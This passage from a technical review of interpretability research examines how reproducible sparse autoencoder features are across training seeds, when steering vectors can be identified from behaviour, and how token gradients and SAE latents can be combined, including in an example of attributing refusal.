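| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
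| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In these two tests, only the baseline whose decoder can move matched fully trained SAEs, although that claim appears in the abstract for the baselines as a group. The versions with a truly random decoder or encoder did clearly worse. The decoder that can move is far from random, because a latent with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. That is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in this model.

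An SAE with a random decoder matched the fully trained SAE on a third test, which uses one latent to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Both had an accuracy of 0.70. But this test measures when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder had been trained normally. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the decoder direction is right.

The experiment also suggests how seed dependence could arise. Suppose two SAEs start from different random directions, and one latent in each moves as far toward the same feature as the third version allows. The two decoder directions would have a cosine of only about 0.36, too low to count as shared, but both SAEs could still score almost as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay fairly close to their starting directions, but this cannot be true of all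 of them, because many latents in GPT-2 are stable.

### Training more consistent SAEs

Some training methods give much more consistent latents than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, using the same layer and dictionary size. (HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well with several different numbers of active latents.)

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
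|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

More consistent SAEs explained less variance. Longer training improved consistency up to a point, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Other groups change how the SAE is trained. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one method that ties each decoder direction to examples from the data, and another that orders the latents and trains the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. Constraints like these can reduce the number of equally good solutions. Another method trains the SAE on text written by the language model itself, because text from elsewhere may be partly unlike anything the model learned from.

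Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs: they collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on interpretability (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two tests that involve switching latents off. Some of its latents became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

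Latents can be consistent across runs and still be incorrect. If the sparsity penalty favours one merged latent for blue squares over separate latents for "blue" and "square", every run may learn the merged one. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were almost equally stable on GPT-2, but in the synthetic test, where the features were known and equally common, one recovered nearly all of them and the other almost none.

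### Similar features in different models

If separately trained language models had the same features, those features would be less likely to be accidents of SAE training. But features are harder to compare across models than across SAE runs on the same model. Two models have different activation spaces, and the residual stream has no preferred axes, so the cosine between their decoder directions is meaningless. Researchers can instead check whether two latents are active on the same text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that found corresponding latents in language models with different architectures.

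Such matches are evidence that the models represent some of the same things. They are weaker evidence when the latents respond to a single word, because an SAE can learn such latents from a random network too. A useful control would be to look for matches between a trained model and a random one.

One study found that latents in neighbouring layers matched well in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Part of that agreement may come from a shared starting point, because Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

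### Not unique, arbitrary or useless?

SAE features can be non-unique without being arbitrary. Freezing the decoder at random directions lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, so dictionaries of the same size do not all work equally well. Separate runs also agree more on a trained network than on a random one, which would not happen if the features were arbitrary. However, how a run divides up a subspace does seem close to arbitrary when many directions fit about equally well.

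SAE features can be useful for some tasks even if they aren't unique. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify, for example, that it will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary, and the evidence on dictionary size suggests that any single SAE misses some features. But detecting a particular concept requires only one latent that works on new examples, whether or not another training run would have found it. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, including steering.

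## Does the choice of feature basis change what steering does?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts may each have a latent for the same concept. Whether steering with either latent gives the same result depends partly on the intervention. Adding αd_i uses only the decoder direction d_i, so two latents with the same direction steer identically with the same α, even if they are active on different text. Clamping a latent or switching it off also uses its value at each token, so the two encoders must produce the same values as well.

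For an added vector, we can estimate the effect of a mismatch from the earlier invented example. The decoder direction in that example had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a token gradient of length 0.5, and adding it with α = 4 raised the logit by 0.2. If we replace that direction with its counterpart from a second SAE, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.7 but otherwise differ at random, the shift is typically between 0.09 and 0.19. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, it is typically between 0.17 and 0.21. If the difference is not random, the shift could in principle be anything from −0.37 to 0.75 even at 0.96, because a small extra component along the gradient can change the logit more than the rest of the vector does.

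### Switching off matched latents

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured such effects directly, though in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models turn an image into one vector per patch, and an SAE decomposes these vectors as it does a language model's activations. For each combination of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions to match each sampled latent with a partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

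The test switches off one latent by subtracting its contribution at every position, then records the change δ in the model's output over 500 images. Switching off the partner instead gives a change δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect had the right direction but half the size would just pass.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
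|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

The criterion in the third column resembles the rule that Paulo and Belrose used to count shared latents. Li gives no separate count for the decoder cosine alone. Almost every pair that passed met the third column's criterion, but many pairs met it and failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents to those in SAEs with random decoder directions.

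A threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. If two latents have a decoder cosine of c, the squared difference between their contributions is at least 1 − c² times the squared size of the first, even if they activate at the same positions. At c = 0.7 that is 0.51, twice the limit. The thresholds that best predicted a pass were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine.

The difference at the edited layer usually affected the output. Comparing the two contributions at that layer, without running the later layers, predicted the wrong outcome for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three main settings. In one exception, which persisted on new images, the two latents had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output.

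The rise from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11 is not clear evidence that latents become more reproducible with depth. Li used the layer 11 setting to design the test, and halving the dictionary there raised the share by about as much as moving from layer 6 to layer 11. Sparsity may also matter. The SAEs at layer 6 had 552 active latents per position, while the smaller SAEs at layer 11 had 76, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more active latents agreed less.

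In another check, Li copied each SAE, keeping its decoder directions but reassigning its encoder vectors among the latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed. Adding the decoder directions with a fixed coefficient would produce identical steering within each pair. The pass rates therefore apply more to switching latents off, and to some extent to clamping them, than to ordinary steering.

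To test whether several latents in the second SAE can together match one latent in the first, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions to that latent's contribution. Among pairs that did not meet the 0.7 rule, at most 11 passed with this sum in any of the three main settings, out of 544 to 2,048 pairs. Two dictionaries can span the same space even if no combination of latents in one is active in the same places as a given latent in the other.

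For language models, the evidence is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off the latents that vary most between runs barely changed GPT-2's predictions, so some disagreements between SAEs may have little effect on the output. But they did not compare each latent with its counterpart. They cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that tests matches between seeds by switching latents off and by substituting one for another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) substitutes matched latents in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and measures the model's prediction loss, but it matches latents between layers rather than between seeds. A direct test of steering would add each decoder direction from a matched pair separately to the same language model and compare the resulting text.

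### Why different vectors can steer alike

Two dissimilar vectors can have the same effect on a token. For a small step, the token's logit changes by α(g_t · v), which stays the same if we add to v any vector perpendicular to g_t. In a model with 768-dimensional activations, these perpendicular vectors span 767 dimensions, but adding most of them would change other tokens' logits.

For small steps, the steering vectors v and v + u have the same effect on every token's logit exactly when u is perpendicular to the gradient of every logit. These vectors u form the null space of the matrix G whose rows are the gradients, which means that Gu = 0.

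In GPT-2, two steering vectors can point in very different directions and have exactly the same effect. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output, on any prompt or at any strength. Suppose a steering vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the direction whose coordinates are all equal. Adding 3 units of that direction gives a new vector whose cosine with the original is only 0.32, but GPT-2's output is the same with either.

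### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the null space to argue that we cannot identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. If Gu = 0 for some nonzero u, then G(v + βu) = Gv for every number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v.

The proof requires G to have a nonzero null space, which its shape does not guarantee, because G has a row for every token in the vocabulary and only d columns. G also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. For the proof to apply to a steering vector reused across prompts, the vector added to it must have no effect on any of them. The GPT-2 direction meets this condition, but the proof does not show that a large set of directions does.

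To estimate how many directions are inert, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts. By their threshold, activations varied in 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so these counts had to be small if each prompt supplied only one activation. More importantly, steering along a direction in which activations seldom vary may still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match the null space of G.

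They also tested steering with difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random unit vector perpendicular to each steering vector and used a classifier to score the outputs for the trait. The average difference in scores was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 test prompts, chance alone would produce differences of around 0.11, so the random vectors had no clear effect on the trait.

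They may still have affected the output. In a separate test, the researchers made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector and measured distances between the next-token logits. The table gives the range over the five traits.

| Distance between logits | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering and v | 44–113 | 88–206 |
| v and v + perpendicular vector | 41–118 | 62–121 |
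| v and a random vector in its place | 58–166 | 101–227 |

Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering had, depending on the model and trait. If the vector were in the null space, the second row would be near zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the distances in the second row are only 47–73% of those in the third. This difference could arise without any null space, because replacing v in the third row removes v's effect as well as adding a random one. If the two effects were equally large and unrelated, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 71%. The ratios for Qwen are between 67% and 73%.

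Another test compared each difference in means with the direction along which the same activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The scores could be similar because neither vector had much effect on sentiment, which can't be checked without the scores for the unsteered model, and the comparison does not include them.

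The results were less uniform on different kinds of prompts. For truthfulness and agreeableness, adding a perpendicular vector changed the score by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to build the vector. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make the measured effect smaller.

The experiments show that quite different vectors can produce similar scores for one trait, so a successful steering vector isn't necessarily the direction the model uses to represent that trait. The experiments don't show that these vectors have the same effect on the rest of the output, so they support a narrower claim than the title suggests.

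### In what sense is a gradient unique?

Computing a token gradient involves no random initialization, so backpropagation gives a single vector once a researcher chooses the model, prompt, layer, position and token, and whether to differentiate the logit or the log-probability.

This vector is the shortest of those that produce a given small shift in the logit. If it is the gradient of a logit, it has no component in the null space of G, whereas a decoder direction may have one.

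Which step is "shortest" depends on how we measure length. If we measure a step by how unusual it would be given the natural variation in activations, the best direction is Cg_t rather than g_t, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The two can differ greatly when activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The gradient also changes with the prompt, so researchers who average it over different examples will get different reusable vectors. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and any two have a cosine of ρ. Two averages over separate sets of N prompts then have a cosine of about

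Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Prompts in each average | Cosine between the averages when ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

With these invented numbers, ten prompts give about the agreement that SAE studies usually require for a match, and 100 prompts reach Li's stricter threshold. More examples make the average more reproducible only if both researchers draw from the same kind of text. Averages over news stories and over computer code may converge to different vectors. An SAE also depends on its training text, and on its random initialization.

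### Do arbitrary features explain the weak link with interference?

In the tenfold comparison, overlap between latents predicted the effect of token gradients much less well than it predicted the effect of decoder directions. Gong and colleagues suggested that this is because gradients are not tied to overlaps defined by the SAE, and because SAE features can be somewhat arbitrary.

If the overlap between two decoder directions depends partly on the SAE's random initialization, it is a noisy measure of how the model relates the two concepts, and its link to the gradient's effect could look weaker than it is. If half the variance in measured overlap were noise, a regression of the gradient's effect on overlap would have about half the slope it would have without the noise.

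The link with decoder directions would still hold in an arbitrary dictionary, because interference depends only on the cosine between those directions. So we would expect the contrast between the two experiments if the features were arbitrary. But we would also expect it if the dictionary were unique, because overlap between decoder directions does not measure how similar the tokens' gradients are. The first of the two suggested reasons is therefore enough to explain the contrast.

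The arbitrariness of the features also does not explain why the target's own gradient steered less well than gradients from interfering latents. The SAE selects the texts and tokens there. Even an arbitrary latent supplies a token, and steering with that token's gradient should raise its logit. Arbitrariness does not easily explain a tenfold difference in strength either. In the example at the start of this section, replacing a decoder direction with one at a cosine of 0.7 reduced the effect by only about 30% on average.

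Other results in the study suggest that overlap is not just an accident of training. Gong and colleagues took 3,800 pairs of latents with high overlap and dissimilar descriptions, and matched each with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. A language model judged the high-overlap pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Another experiment put tokens associated with an interfering latent before the prompt and checked whether target words, such as place names, entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. Tokens from high-overlap latents worked better than random ones in 13 of 15 combinations of model and target in the main results, though often by only one or two percentage points. Several other kinds of target showed no clear pattern. Both tests use overlaps that appear in both GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M, which would filter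 out many overlaps peculiar to a single dictionary.

Researchers could test the arbitrariness explanation by training several SAEs and repeating the gradient experiment using only latents that reappear in nearly every run. If unstable features had hidden the link between overlap and steering, the measured link should be stronger with these latents. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by measuring the cosine between the two tokens' gradients. Gong and colleagues report neither test.

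### Using gradients and SAEs together

A gradient can show which latents influence a behaviour. For refusal, take a direction u that represents refusal at a later layer, such as a difference in means, and let r be the activation's dot product with u there. Backpropagation gives ∇r, the gradient of r with respect to an earlier activation. Projecting this gradient onto each decoder direction gives a score

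s_i = d_i · ∇r

which estimates how much r rises for each unit of d_i added. Multiplying s_i by the latent's current value, f_i(h), estimates how much the latent contributes to refusal on this prompt.

These two numbers can rank latents differently. Suppose a latent for weapons has a value of 6 and a score of 0.05, while a second latent is off and has a score of 0.2. The weapons latent contributes 0.3 to refusal on this prompt and the second contributes nothing, but adding the second latent's direction would raise r four times as fast as adding the weapons latent's. Both numbers are first-order estimates, so the researcher still has to check them by steering with the latents or switching them off.

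The choice of SAE changes the list of latents but not the gradient. If e is the reconstruction error,

∇r · h = Σ f_i(h) s_i + ∇r · b_dec + ∇r · e

and the left side does not involve an SAE. Another SAE might divide the weapons latent's 0.3 between two latents, at 0.2 and 0.1. Its labels would give a different account of the refusal even though the underlying gradient is the same.

Feeding a steering vector into the SAE's encoder and reading off the active latents can give a misleading interpretation of the vector. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons. The encoder was trained on activations, and a steering vector is not a typical activation. A steering vector can also point against a decoder direction, which a latent cannot represent because its value cannot be negative.

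For example, suppose a latent has a bias of −8, and its input before the bias is 12 on texts with a property and 9 on texts without it. Its values are then 4 and 1, so it rises by 3 with the property. Feeding the difference in means into the encoder gives 3 − 8 = −5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the latent disappears from the explanation. Multiplying the vector by 4 makes the latent active, although the vector's direction has not changed. If the latent were less active on texts with the property, the correct change would be negative, and the encoder cannot output a negative value at any scale.

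Encoding the two sets of texts first and then subtracting their average latent values avoids both problems. *Qwen-Scope* selects latents this way. Luo and colleagues instead compare the difference in means with the decoder directions, without using the encoder. But decoder directions overlap, so a latent can score highly even if it is not active in either set of texts.
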